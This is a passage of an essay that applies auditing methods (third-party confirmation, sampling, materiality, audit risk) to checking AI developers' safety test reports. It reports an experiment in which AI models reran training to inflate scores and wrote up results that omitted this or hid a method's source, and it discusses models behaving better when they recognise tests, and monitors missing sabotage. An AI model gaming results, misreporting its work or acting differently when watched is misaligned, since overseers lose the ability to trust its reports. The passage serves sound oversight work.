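A bank is a good source of evidence about a company's balance because it keeps its own record for its own purposes, it has no reason to overstate what it owes, and the auditor can contact it directly. Nobody outside an AI developer has an equivalent record of what a model did in the developer's internal tests, but some outsiders have records of related facts, and others can produce new evidence.

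The closest equivalent is probably the cloud provider, whose billing records can confirm how many chips the developer used, for how long and on which dates. Suppose a developer reports that its 10,000 test runs took 50,000 chip-hours, and the provider's records show 80,000 chip-hours under the same project. The unreported 30,000 may have an innocent explanation, but the reviewer now knows to ask about them. It would be better to ask the provider for the number than to show it the developer's figure and ask if it agrees.

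A cloud provider usually can't tell from a bill what the computers were doing, so it can't confirm that a run was a safety test or that the model behaved well in it. The provider also may not be independent. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic while selling it computing power, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. An auditor could still use their confirmations, but under AS 2310 would have to take these ties into account. When Google tests its own models on its own machines, there is no outside provider to ask.

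Outsiders can also rerun the tests. Auditors call this reperformance, and it gives the reviewer direct evidence of how the model behaves now. It can show that a published result is badly wrong, but it cannot recover a deleted run, and it is less good at confirming rare events. If a model takes an unauthorised action in 12 of 10,000 runs, an outsider who repeats 1,000 runs has about a 30% chance of seeing none.

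An auditor who relies on an expert hired by the company must ask whether the company could significantly affect the expert's judgment, for example through a contract or a financial relationship. The greater that influence is, the more persuasive the evidence for the expert's conclusions must be. By that standard, a reviewer should give less weight to a rerun by a paid contractor in the developer's office, using the developer's testing software and time limit, than to a rerun by someone who chose the conditions.

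Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, don't depend on a developer's fees and may know things that private testers don't, especially about weapons. They can confirm what they tested, when, and what they found, but they can't confirm that the developer's internal results are complete unless they have access to its logs. They may also be unable to publish their findings, which can leave outsiders with only the developer's summary, much like an auditor who has only the audited company's copy of a bank statement. An approver should ask the government testers directly. If the law or an agreement prevents them from answering, the approver should look for other evidence, as an auditor does when a bank doesn't reply.

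Fingerprints of model weights help with a narrower problem, which is checking that the released model is the one that was tested. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and a cryptographic hash function turns a file of them into a short code. Changing even one number will, for practical purposes, always change the code. If testers record the code for the file they examined and the release version later produces the same code, the two files are identical. This matters because developers keep revising their models. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots of them and may differ slightly from the scores it published before.

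A fingerprint doesn't show how the model behaves. Two systems with the same weights can act differently if one has different instructions, different tools or weaker safeguards. A harmless conversion of the file to save memory would also change the fingerprint, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If the developer computes both fingerprints and sends them to the reviewer, the reviewer is again relying on the developer's own evidence. The reviewer or a trusted third party needs to compute them from the files, and also needs a way to check that the computers serving users are running the same weights.

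Finally, evidence can come from the developer's own staff. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews in the access that an auditor should get, along with records of how the company allocates its computing power and makes decisions. Interviews can help an auditor find out what to look for. An engineer might mention a test missing from the safety report, which the auditor could then search for in the logs. But a sincere employee can still be wrong. At McKesson & Robbins, directors testified that they had no doubt about the president's integrity until the fraud came out. The bookkeepers could have described every false sale as they had recorded it, and an interviewer would have had little reason to disbelieve them.

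A reviewer would learn more by combining these checks. To test the claim of 12 unauthorised actions in 10,000 runs, the reviewer could use a fingerprint to identify the model, the cloud provider's records to look for unexplained runs, and a small rerun to see whether the rate is plausible. This would make a large omission hard to hide, though a few deleted transcripts could still go unnoticed.

### When an AI system produced the evidence

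A developer may use one AI model to run a safety test, another to grade the transcripts and a third to write the summary. In audit terms, all of this is information produced by the company, even if no employee wrote it, because the developer selected the models, wrote their instructions and decided which outputs to keep. A reviewer would have to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, as with any other company record.

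An experiment by the research group Epoch AI gives a concrete reason to do so. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new technique for training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently developed and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for the method's slower training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

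The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a higher score, and their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. In a further test, OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from the human technique, which it had apparently memorised, but it did not disclose where the method came from.

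Owen and Bye observe that the write-ups misled mainly by leaving things out, not by saying anything directly untrue. An auditor who picked a reported run and checked that it took place would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem because they could read the transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and had to check each result. Someone with only the write-up would have had much less evidence.

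This was one research task with a few models, and it was not a safety evaluation. The instruction to beat a baseline may have encouraged the models to make their results look good. Owen and Bye also say it is unclear how much of the behavior was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. An incomplete write-up is poor evidence whatever the cause, though a reviewer may need other methods if a model is trying to deceive.

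The same habit would distort a safety result. Suppose an AI agent carries out the 10,000-run test ten times and reports only the test with the fewest unauthorised actions. If the model averages 12 unauthorised actions per test, and these occur independently, the lowest of the ten counts will average about 7. Each reported action would be real and correctly graded, but the published rate would be about 40% too low.

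A common answer is to have a second AI model check the first. How much this adds depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses 10% of the real incidents. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of incidents. If they always miss the same incidents, both will miss 10%, and the second model adds nothing. In general, when each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is p² + r·p(1 − p). With p = 10% and r = 0.5, that share is 5.5%.

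Two models from the same family usually share much of their training data and many of their training methods, so they are likely to miss some of the same problems. A reviewer shouldn't count a second grader from the same family as independent confirmation, just as an auditor wouldn't count a second letter from the same bank clerk. A model from another company is probably a better check, but its errors won't be fully independent either, because developers train on much of the same public text and some train on the outputs of other companies' models.

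A reviewer can measure the overlap. People could read a selection of transcripts, including some that both graders had passed, without seeing either grader's marks, and count the real incidents that both had missed. Agreement on 99% of transcripts could mean either that both graders are accurate or that both miss the same behavior.

A reviewer can also run a grader independently, with their own instructions, on transcripts taken straight from the developer's logs. The developer then no longer controls the grading, but shared errors are still possible. If the reviewer rents the grader from the same developer, the reviewer controls the process but still relies on a model closely related to the one under test.

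The distinction matters for one of the access arrangements that Brundage and colleagues propose, in which AI systems summarise or analyse records too sensitive for the auditor to see. This could give the auditor information that a developer would otherwise refuse to share. But if the developer chooses the model and writes its instructions, the auditor gets evidence produced by the company about records that no outsider has read. The auditor could reduce that problem by choosing the model, writing the instructions, and comparing a few summaries with the original records at the developer's office.

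## How much has to be tested to support an opinion on the whole?

Auditors give an opinion on a whole account after examining a small part of it, and reviewers of AI test runs will often have to do the same. At ten minutes per transcript, one person working full time would need about ten months to read all 10,000 transcripts in the running example. Auditors use a simple model to decide how much risk they can accept in their own tests, then use sampling theory to turn that risk into the number of items to test.

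### The audit risk model

The model multiplies three risks:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, inherent risk is how prone an assertion is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls won't prevent or catch the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's tests will miss it. The first two depend on the company, so the auditor can only assess them, but can reduce detection risk by doing more work.

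Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 100%. If the company's controls would catch a material misstatement half the time, control risk is 50%. The auditor can then accept a detection risk of 10%, because 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the controls would catch none, control risk is 100% and detection risk has to fall to 5%.

In the AI example, the misstatement might be many grading mistakes. Inherent risk would be the chance that the grader made them, control risk would be the chance that the developer's own checks missed them, and detection risk would be the chance that the reviewer misses them too.

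These percentages are judgments, and the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, warns that the model is not a formula covering every factor. Multiplying the risks also treats them as independent, which is a poor assumption when fraud is involved. A manager who invents sales may also override the control that should catch them and forge the invoices the auditor will examine.

Audit risk can also be mistaken for the chance that a clean opinion is wrong, which is higher. Suppose inherent and control risk together leave 50 of 100 companies with materially wrong accounts, and detection risk is 10%. Auditors will catch 45 of the 50 and pass the other five, so audit risk is 5%. But if they also pass all 50 companies with sound accounts, five of the 55 clean opinions are wrong, or about 9%. Someone approving an AI system needs to know the equivalent of the 9% figure, which is how likely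 the system is to be unsafe now that it has passed.

International auditors may soon be able to rely on the model more heavily. They currently have to test every material balance directly, however low the risk. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board, explains that the proposals would drop this rule. Tests of controls alone could be enough if inherent risk is not near the top of the range, the auditor has not classed the risk as significant, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. The IAASB (2026) is taking comments until December 15. Copying this for AI safety reports would be premature, because a control that worked for last year's AI model may not work for a more capable one.

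### Why 59 clean items can be enough

Suppose a company's staff skip a required approval in a share p of payments. A payment chosen at random has its approval with probability 1 − p, so n random payments all have it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor picks the highest rate of skipped approvals that would be tolerable, and wants at most a 5% chance of a clean sample if the true rate is that high. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

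n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a tolerable rate p of 5%, the answer is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. For 1%, the auditor needs 299. When p is small, 3/p is a good approximation because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. In a similar example from the PCAOB, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may accept that the true rate is probably not above 5%.

Auditors call this 95% confidence. It means that if the true rate were 5% or more, fewer than one in 20 such samples would come back clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 5%. That chance also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

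The formula shows how much extra work a weak control causes. The table assumes an audit risk of 5%, an inherent risk of 100%, a tolerable error rate of 5% and no other tests.

| Control risk | Detection risk the auditor can accept | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 14 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |
| 100% | 5% | 59 |

Population size hardly affects how many items an auditor has to test, unless the population is small. To rule out an error rate of 5% among 100 items, the auditor needs an error-free sample of 45. For both 10,000 and ten million items, the required sample size is 59.

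Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large accounting firms and found that their policies for testing controls implied samples of 22 to 59 items. The 22-item sample comes from tolerating a 10% deviation rate at 90% confidence. The firms usually planned for no deviations.

Two of the firms said that an auditor who finds a deviation could double the sample and accept the control if the extra items had no deviations. Doing this once, after a single deviation in 59 items, raises the chance of accepting a control with a 5% failure rate from 4.8% to about 5.6%. That increase seems harmless, but the risk would be much larger if the auditor kept extending the sample until the result looked acceptable.

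Two rules in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard, would be useful for AI reviews. If the auditor can't examine a selected item, such as a lost document, or test it another way, the item counts as an error. A reviewer who asks for 59 transcripts and receives 57 should therefore count the missing two as failures. The auditor also can't dismiss an error as a one-off without doing extra work to become highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest. A developer that calls an incident a one-off should have to meet the same requirement.

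### Sampling dollars instead of items

An error in a $5 million balance usually matters more than one in a $500 balance. Auditors deal with this through monetary unit sampling, which treats each dollar in the account as a separate item:

n = book value × 3.0 / tolerable misstatement

Tolerable misstatement is the largest total error the auditor can accept in the account. If customers owe a company $200 million and the auditor can tolerate an error of $10 million, the sample size is 200 × 3.0 / 10 = 60. This is the same calculation as before, because $10 million is 5% of $200 million and 3/0.05 is 60.

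To choose the 60, the auditor lists the customers' balances with a running total, picks a random starting point, and takes one dollar in every $3.33 million. The auditor examines the whole balance containing each chosen dollar. A balance of $3.33 million or more is certain to be chosen, a balance of $1 million has a 30% chance, and a balance of $10,000 has a 0.3% chance. If all the examined balances are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the account is not overstated by $10 million or more.

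The method assumes that no balance is overstated by more than its full recorded amount. It is also poor at finding understatement, because a debt recorded at zero has no dollars to sample.

The National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who began studying statistical sampling for the firm in the late 1950s. Ordinary statistical methods estimate uncertainty from how much the errors in a sample vary. Audit samples often contain no errors, and then these methods give an uncertainty of zero. They also do badly when errors are rare. In a simulation where 1% of items were overstated and each sample had 100 items, the true error was above the top of the supposed 95% range in 48.5% of samples, when it should have been above it in only 2.5%.

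AI evaluators can make the same mistake. If sabotage appears in none of 10,000 test runs, the ordinary error bar has zero width, even though the true rate could be as high as 0.03%.

Auditors also accept some very small samples. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that 30% confidence was appropriate when inherent and control risk were low and its analytical procedures, which compare the figures with what the auditor expects, were effective. At that level, the $200 million account would need about 7 items instead of 60. So small a sample can be reasonable if the other evidence is good, but a reviewer who copied the sample size for an AI test without such evidence would learn very little.

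### Random samples and hand-picked items

The PCAOB allows auditors to pick specific items to test instead of sampling at random, such as every sale over $1 million or every transaction that looks suspicious. This is often the best way to find errors, but the auditor can't project the results to the rest of the account. Under amendments in a 2024 SEC notice, an auditor who picks specific items must consider whether the remaining items could contain a material misstatement, and test them if so.

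Suppose a reviewer reads the 12 flagged runs and the 50 strangest transcripts, and finds three grading mistakes. They are worth knowing about, but they don't show that the grader got 5% of all transcripts wrong. The same applies to tests designed to provoke bad behavior. A model might fail 20% of them but almost never fail in ordinary use, or pass all of them but fail in some way that the testers didn't think of. A safety report should give these results separately from those of a random sample.

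The items in a random sample also have to be chosen truly at random. Five of the six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues allowed "haphazard" selection for tests of controls, in which auditors pick items without a system while trying to avoid bias. The survey cites evidence that auditors may struggle to avoid it. A reviewer can avoid this problem by using a random number generator to pick runs from the full log, without telling the developer in advance which ones were picked.

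### What 59 transcripts can show about 10,000 runs

Suppose the reviewer draws 59 transcripts at random, regrades them and agrees with every original mark. This is strong evidence against widespread misgrading, because if the grader had misgraded 500 of the 10,000, the reviewer would probably have found at least one mistake. But it does little to support the published figure of 12 incidents, because the grader could have missed 100 more and the reviewer would still have had a better than even chance of seeing none of them.

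A formula in *Checking election outcome accuracy* (2009), a paper on auditing vote counts, gives the chance that a random sample contains at least one bad item. If b of N items are bad and the auditor draws n, the chance is 1 − (N − b choose n) / (N choose n). For a single bad item, this is simply n/N. With 59 transcripts from 10,000 runs, it gives:

| Bad runs the grader missed | Chance that the 59 transcripts include at least one |
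|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59% |
| 10 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 500 | 95% |

The election paper starts from the smallest number of miscounted units that could change who won, then chooses a sample large enough to have a good chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer could do the same with transcripts. If it would take hundreds of grading mistakes to change the decision, 59 transcripts may be enough. If a single act of sabotage would change it, the reviewer would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding it, so it would make sense to read them all.

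### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures would be unacceptable even at a rate of one in a million. By the 3/p rule, a developer would need about three million clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that level. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. In the running example, finding no sabotage in 10,000 runs rules out only rates above about 0.03%. At a million runs a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 acts of sabotage daily.

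A large developer might be able to do three million runs. At five chip-hours each, the runs would take 15 million chip-hours, or about 1,700 chips running for a year. But people would need 500,000 hours to read the transcripts at ten minutes each, so AI systems would have to do most of the grading.

A developer can sometimes avoid such a large test by splitting the failure into two parts. Suppose harm happens only if the model misbehaves and a monitor misses it. If each has a probability of one in 1,000 and they are independent, the probability of harm is one in a million. About 3,000 clean trials of the model and 3,000 staged misbehaviors, all caught by the monitor, would be more than enough evidence. As in the audit risk model, the assumption of independence is the weak point, because the model may misbehave in the ways the monitor is bad at spotting.

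### When the assumptions fail

Random selection lets a reviewer generalise from 59 transcripts to the 10,000 runs they came from. Generalising from those runs to real use is harder, because developers write or choose the test tasks and nobody can sample future use at random. If the tests contain only software tasks, a reviewer would learn little from even a million of them about how the model handles a bank account.

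Repeated tests can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 10,000 runs are 100 tasks repeated 100 times each. If the model tends to fail on particular tasks, the repeats add less information than new tasks would. Statisticians can adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats per task and r is the correlation between their results. With r = 0.1, the 10,000 runs count as about 917 independent runs. Zero failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 0.33%, eleven times the earlier limit.

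The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. AI models can sometimes tell the two apart, and a larger sample doesn't solve this. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its test runs and never oversteps in those, but oversteps in 1% of all other runs, including real use. A test of 10,000 runs will show about 10 incidents, and a test of a million will show about 1,000. The larger test gives a more precise estimate, but both give a rate of about 0.1%, when the rate in real use is 1%.

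A model may behave differently in tests than in actual work. Auditors would class this as nonsampling risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than having examined only part of the data. A reviewer can reduce it by making tests more realistic and drawing some transcripts from actual work, such as the developer's internal use of the model before release. If the failure rate is much higher in those transcripts than in the tests, the test results are a poor guide to how the model behaves in actual work.

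### When software reads everything

Auditors increasingly use software to check every transaction in an account, for example by matching the quantity on each invoice to the quantity shipped. This removes sampling risk, but the PCAOB notes that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a material misstatement. The procedure may be the wrong one, or the auditor may not recognise an error when examining it.

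Some accounting firms asked the PCAOB whether testing every item in a population and finding no problems would be enough evidence by itself. According to the SEC notice, the PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary. It added that an auditor who had matched all of a company's invoices to its shipping records might still need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' orders and payments.

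An AI reviewer that reads all 10,000 transcripts is in a similar position. It is worth using because it can find a single bad run that a sample read by people would almost certainly miss. But people still have to measure how often it makes mistakes, including mistakes it shares with the original grader.

Suppose the AI reviewer flags 40 transcripts and passes 9,960. People can read all 40 to remove the false alarms. They can also read a random sample of 299 passed transcripts, but if all of those are clean, they can only conclude with 95% confidence that the reviewer missed incidents in no more than about 1% of the transcripts it passed, or 100 transcripts. If it missed 12, people would have to read about 2,200 passed transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

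Planting known incidents is more efficient. The reviewer could hide 59 transcripts of unauthorised actions among the others and see how many the AI system flags. If it flags all 59, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of incidents like those. If it also found 12 real incidents, it has probably missed no more than one or two of the same kind. It is hard to make the planted incidents realistic and varied enough, and a system that catches every obvious one may still miss a subtle one.

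## How large must an error be to change the opinion?

Auditors have to decide how much error is tolerable before they can choose a sample size, and whether an error they find matters before they can deal with it. Both are judgments of materiality. A material error leads to a qualified or adverse opinion unless management corrects it, while immaterial errors can stay in the accounts.

### The reasonable shareholder

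The US definition comes from a takeover case. National Industries owned 34% of TSC Industries and had five nominees among TSC's ten directors. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a document asking them to approve a sale of all TSC's assets to National, and the shareholders approved it. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the document left out some facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

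In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's standard that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Court found this standard too low, because managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivia. It instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the omitted fact important when voting. The fact doesn't have to be important enough to change the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

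The document had already disclosed National's 34% stake and its five directors, so the Court refused to say that the chairman's other job was so obviously important that reasonable people couldn't disagree. It sent the case back. It also said that leaving out the stake and the directors would have been materially misleading. Whether an omission is material therefore depends on what else the reader has been told.

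### From $100 million to $3.75 million

To plan tests, an auditor must set materiality for the accounts as a whole as a specified amount. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), since renumbered AS 2105, requires this but gives no percentage, so audit firms have developed their own guidelines. According to *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, the manuals of six of the eight largest firms expect, suggest or require 5% of pre-tax income.

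If materiality is set at 5% of pre-tax profit, a company with a profit of $100 million has a materiality of $5 million. The auditor then sets a lower working threshold for each account, called the tolerable misstatement. The manuals put it at 50% to 90% of materiality, and 75% would give $3.75 million. The remaining $1.25 million is a margin for errors that the auditor doesn't find.

Suppose the company has overstated its inventory by $3 million and what its customers owe by another $3 million. Neither error reaches $5 million, but together they come to $6 million. With samples designed around a $5 million limit, the auditor could have up to a 17% chance of missing each error and a 3% chance of missing both. A $3.75 million limit requires larger samples and cuts those chances to about 9% and 0.8%.

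The auditor must also set lower limits for accounts where readers would care about smaller errors, such as dealings with a director's own business. If profit turns out to be $60 million, materiality at 5% falls to $3 million, and the tests already done may no longer be enough.

### Why a $4,000 error can count as $500,000

If a sample contains an error, the rest of the account probably contains others, so the auditor projects the error onto the whole account. Suppose customers owe the company $200 million. With a working threshold of $3.75 million, monetary unit sampling picks one dollar in every $1.25 million, or 160 in all. One of those dollars belongs to a $10,000 balance that should have been $6,000. The company has overstated that balance by 40%, and the chosen dollar represents $1.25 million of the account, so the projected error is 40% of that amount, or $500,000.

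That is only a best estimate. If all 160 balances had been right, the auditor could have been 95% confident that the overstatement was below $3.75 million. With this one error, the limit rises to about $4.6 million. The auditor has to do more testing or get management to find the cause and correct the account. Correcting the $4,000 alone would barely reduce the estimated overstatement.

The same arithmetic applies to errors in grading test transcripts. Suppose a reviewer regrades a random 500 of the 10,000 runs and finds one unauthorised action that the grader missed. The best estimate is that the grader missed 20 in all, which would raise the total from the reported 12 to 32, and it could plausibly have missed as many as 90. If the developer only changes "12" to "13" in its safety report, it corrects the error the reviewer found but ignores those that probably remain in the other 9,500 runs.

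### Small errors that matter

In the late 1990s, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt complained that companies were deliberately recording errors below a percentage ceiling and then calling them immaterial, as FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* recounts. The agency's staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which describes a company whose errors overstate its profit by 4%. The staff say that management and the auditor may not assume the errors are immaterial just because they are under 5%. They accept 5% as a first step, but say that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

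The bulletin lists nine considerations that may make a small error material, including whether it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, raises managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction. An error of $1 million, or 0.1% of sales, would let a company with $1 billion of sales report a $500,000 profit instead of a $500,000 loss. A $200,000 bribe recorded as a consulting fee would hardly affect a profit of $100 million, but it could result in a large fine or the loss of the company's biggest contract. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2017) likewise warns that a small illegal payment can be material because of its possible consequences.

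Auditors also shouldn't assume that a small deliberate error is immaterial. Managers who adjust a figure on purpose presumably think investors will care about the difference. Auditors can't offset one material error against another either. If a company overstates its revenue and expenses by the same large amount, its profit is right but its accounts are still misleading.

AS 2105 says it is ordinarily not practical to design tests to find errors that are material only because of their nature. An auditor who comes across the $200,000 bribe has to take it seriously, but the planned tests may never find it. This gap would be more serious in AI safety, where a single event may matter more than everything else in the report.

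### How auditors and companies use the discretion

*Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms* (Eilifsen and Messier, 2015) found a high level of consistency in the benchmarks that eight large firms prescribe. Practice varies more. British auditors have to disclose their thresholds, and in the first year those based on profit ranged from 3% to 10% of profit, according to a regulator's review cited in *The Effect of Materiality Disclosures on Investors' Decision Making* (Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2018). Some of this variation is probably justified, because some companies are riskier than others.

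Disclosing the threshold may not help readers much. In an experiment in the same paper, professional investors were more likely to increase their investment when the auditor's threshold was 10% of profit than when it was 4%. Yet a higher threshold normally means less audit work. On average, the 246 participants thought the threshold should be about 10%.

Looser thresholds do seem to weaken audits. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, used the actual threshold amounts that auditors had reported to the PCAOB. Auditors with looser thresholds worked fewer hours and proposed smaller corrections, and in extreme cases their clients more often had to restate their accounts later. *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, by the same researchers, examined corrections that auditors proposed and management declined to make. Waived corrections were more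 common where managers had an incentive to meet an earnings target, and were associated with more frequent material misstatements. These are correlations, but they fit Levitt's complaint.

Acito and colleagues read companies' explanations of their errors in response to 108 SEC letters. In about half of the explanations where a company called its error immaterial, it disclosed that it had misstated at least one period's earnings by 23.7% or more. Low profits explain part of this, because even a small error is a large percentage of a very small profit. But between 17% and 26% of companies' claims that their profits had been abnormally low looked doubtful, and the SEC challenged none of them. In about 40% of the explanations, the company conceded that at least one of the bulletin's nine considerations counted against it. The SEC challenged about 16% of the explanations overall. It probably asks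 about the harder cases, so these figures may make errors look worse than they ordinarily are.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, has long defended judgment over formulas. According to the SEC bulletin, the board argues that only people with all the facts can judge materiality, and that no general standard could cover everything an experienced person would consider. A 2011 Supreme Court case supports this. The maker of Zicam, a cold remedy, had not told investors about reports that users lost their sense of smell. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* explains that the Court affirmed a ruling that such information could be material without a statistically significant link between the product and the loss of smell. A rule requiring statistical significance would have let the company ignore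 an early warning. Such a rule would also let an AI developer ignore the first few reports of a model sabotaging its users' work.

The defence is convincing when judgment is used to treat a small error as material, which is what the SEC's staff had in mind. Acito and colleagues mostly found judgment used to excuse large errors. It would be reasonable to demand much better reasons for excusing a large error than for treating a small one as material.

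### Safety failures don't add up like money

If a company overstates its inventory by $3 million and understates what customers owe it by $2 million, its profit is $1 million too high. Both errors are in dollars, so an auditor can combine them and compare the net error with a $5 million threshold. Safety failures have no common unit, so they can't be combined this way. A thousand unauthorised looks at a harmless file don't equal one theft of a model's weights, and a thousand correct refusals don't make up for that theft.

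A minor failure that happens a thousand times a day may do a lot of harm in total, and it may have the same cause as a rare, serious one. A reviewer would still need separate limits for different kinds of failure, as an auditor sets separate limits for sensitive accounts.

Suppose a reviewer finds these errors in the safety report on the 10,000 runs:

- Staff dropped 400 runs containing 30 unauthorised actions, so the true rate is 0.40%, not 0.12%.
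- The grader marked one act of sabotage as an ordinary unauthorised action, so "sabotaged none" is false.
- In a separate test, the model succeeded in 21% of attempts when told to sabotage a task without being caught, and the report gives 18%.

The developer has promised to add stronger safeguards before release if the last figure reaches 20%. It has also promised not to release the model if it commits any sabotage in the 10,000 runs or takes unauthorised actions in 0.5% of them. The table applies three possible tests of materiality. For expected harm, it assumes a million runs a day and invented costs of $10 per unauthorised action and $100,000 per act of sabotage.

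| Error | Does it move the model across a capability threshold? | Would it change the release decision? | How much does it alter expected harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dropped incidents | No | No | About $28,000 a day |
| One misgraded act of sabotage | No | Yes | About $10 million a day |
| 18% that should be 21% | Yes | Yes, because release needs stronger safeguards | Unknown without knowing how often the model would try |

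The capability test is the easiest to apply, because the developer has already written down the threshold. A small error is material if it moves a result across that threshold, as in the SEC's example of an error that turns a loss into a profit. But the test treats an error that moves the figure from 25% to 60% as immaterial, since both are above the threshold. It also doesn't measure what the model does with its capabilities, so it misses the sabotage.

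The Supreme Court rejected a test of materiality that asked whether an error would have changed a shareholder vote. Nobody can be certain how a vote would have gone with better information, and management controls what the document given to shareholders contains. The equivalent test for AI, whether an error would change the release decision, sounds closer to what an approver needs. But if a developer intends to release the model whatever the results, no error could be material under that test.

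Expected harm is the only one of the three that accounts for both frequency and severity, so it explains why one act of sabotage can outweigh 30 lesser incidents. However, its inputs are uncertain. Observing one act in 10,000 runs is consistent with anything from about three to 560 acts a day, and the $100,000 figure is also open to dispute. US courts similarly weigh probability against magnitude for uncertain events such as mergers. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* objects that this approach doesn't say how large the product of probability and magnitude must be, and that jurors who know an event happened may overestimate how likely it had seemed.

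The Court's original test, whether a reasonable approver would consider the error important, may work better than any of these. A rate more than three times the published one is probably important, and certainly is if staff dropped the runs to improve the result. To leave less room for interpretation, the approver could list in advance the errors that are material at any size, such as a hidden act of sabotage or a missed capability threshold. For routine failures, the approver could set a working threshold below the release limit. If the limit is 0.5% and the working threshold is 0.375%, the true rate of 0.40% would be a reason for further testing.

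### "Material" in the Illinois law

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed a law on frontier AI on July 6, 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, outside auditors will have to describe any "material deviations" from the law's safety requirements. The act also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. It gives no numerical test for either phrase.

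A "material deviation" is a failure to do what the law requires, so there may be no figure to compare with a threshold. A developer that changes its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version. Publishing on day 31 would be a deviation, but one unlikely to matter to readers. Releasing a model without the promised review of its safeguards would probably be material even if the model turned out to be harmless, because readers rely on that review.

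The ban on misleading statements resembles the rule in the TSC case, and a court might borrow its reasonable-reader test. The court would then have to decide who the reader is. The shareholders in TSC were voting on a sale, whereas the Illinois law names no particular reader or decision. The false "12 in 10,000" might also fall outside the ban, since opening a forbidden file is far from a catastrophe. The ban would more easily cover the figure if the developer had used it to argue that the model won't escape its control. If an AI grader's mistake caused the error, the good-faith exception might depend on whether anyone had checked the grader.

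The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold for the size of the harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. Sixty incidents with one death each would not count, so the law doesn't add small harms together either.

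But the definition sets no probability. It refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", but "material" is the word that needs explaining. Courts would have to draw the line somewhere between a one in ten chance of 51 deaths, which surely qualifies, and a one in a billion chance, which surely doesn't. If they weigh probability against magnitude, a fairly small chance should be enough for harm on this scale. Their answer could matter elsewhere, because the law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

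In a financial audit, the auditor sets the materiality level, because management could otherwise set it above the size of its own errors. An AI auditor may be tempted to use the developer's own capability thresholds instead, since developers will have to publish how they define them. The Illinois law leaves room for auditors to set the level themselves. It requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards and describe their methods, so they could state which errors they treated as material and why.

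## What must an auditor do when the evidence may be meant to deceive?

An auditor can choose the right sample size and a sensible materiality threshold and still reach the wrong opinion if someone has prepared the evidence to pass the tests. Auditing standards address this by requiring professional skepticism and a set of procedures that auditors must carry out even when they suspect nothing.

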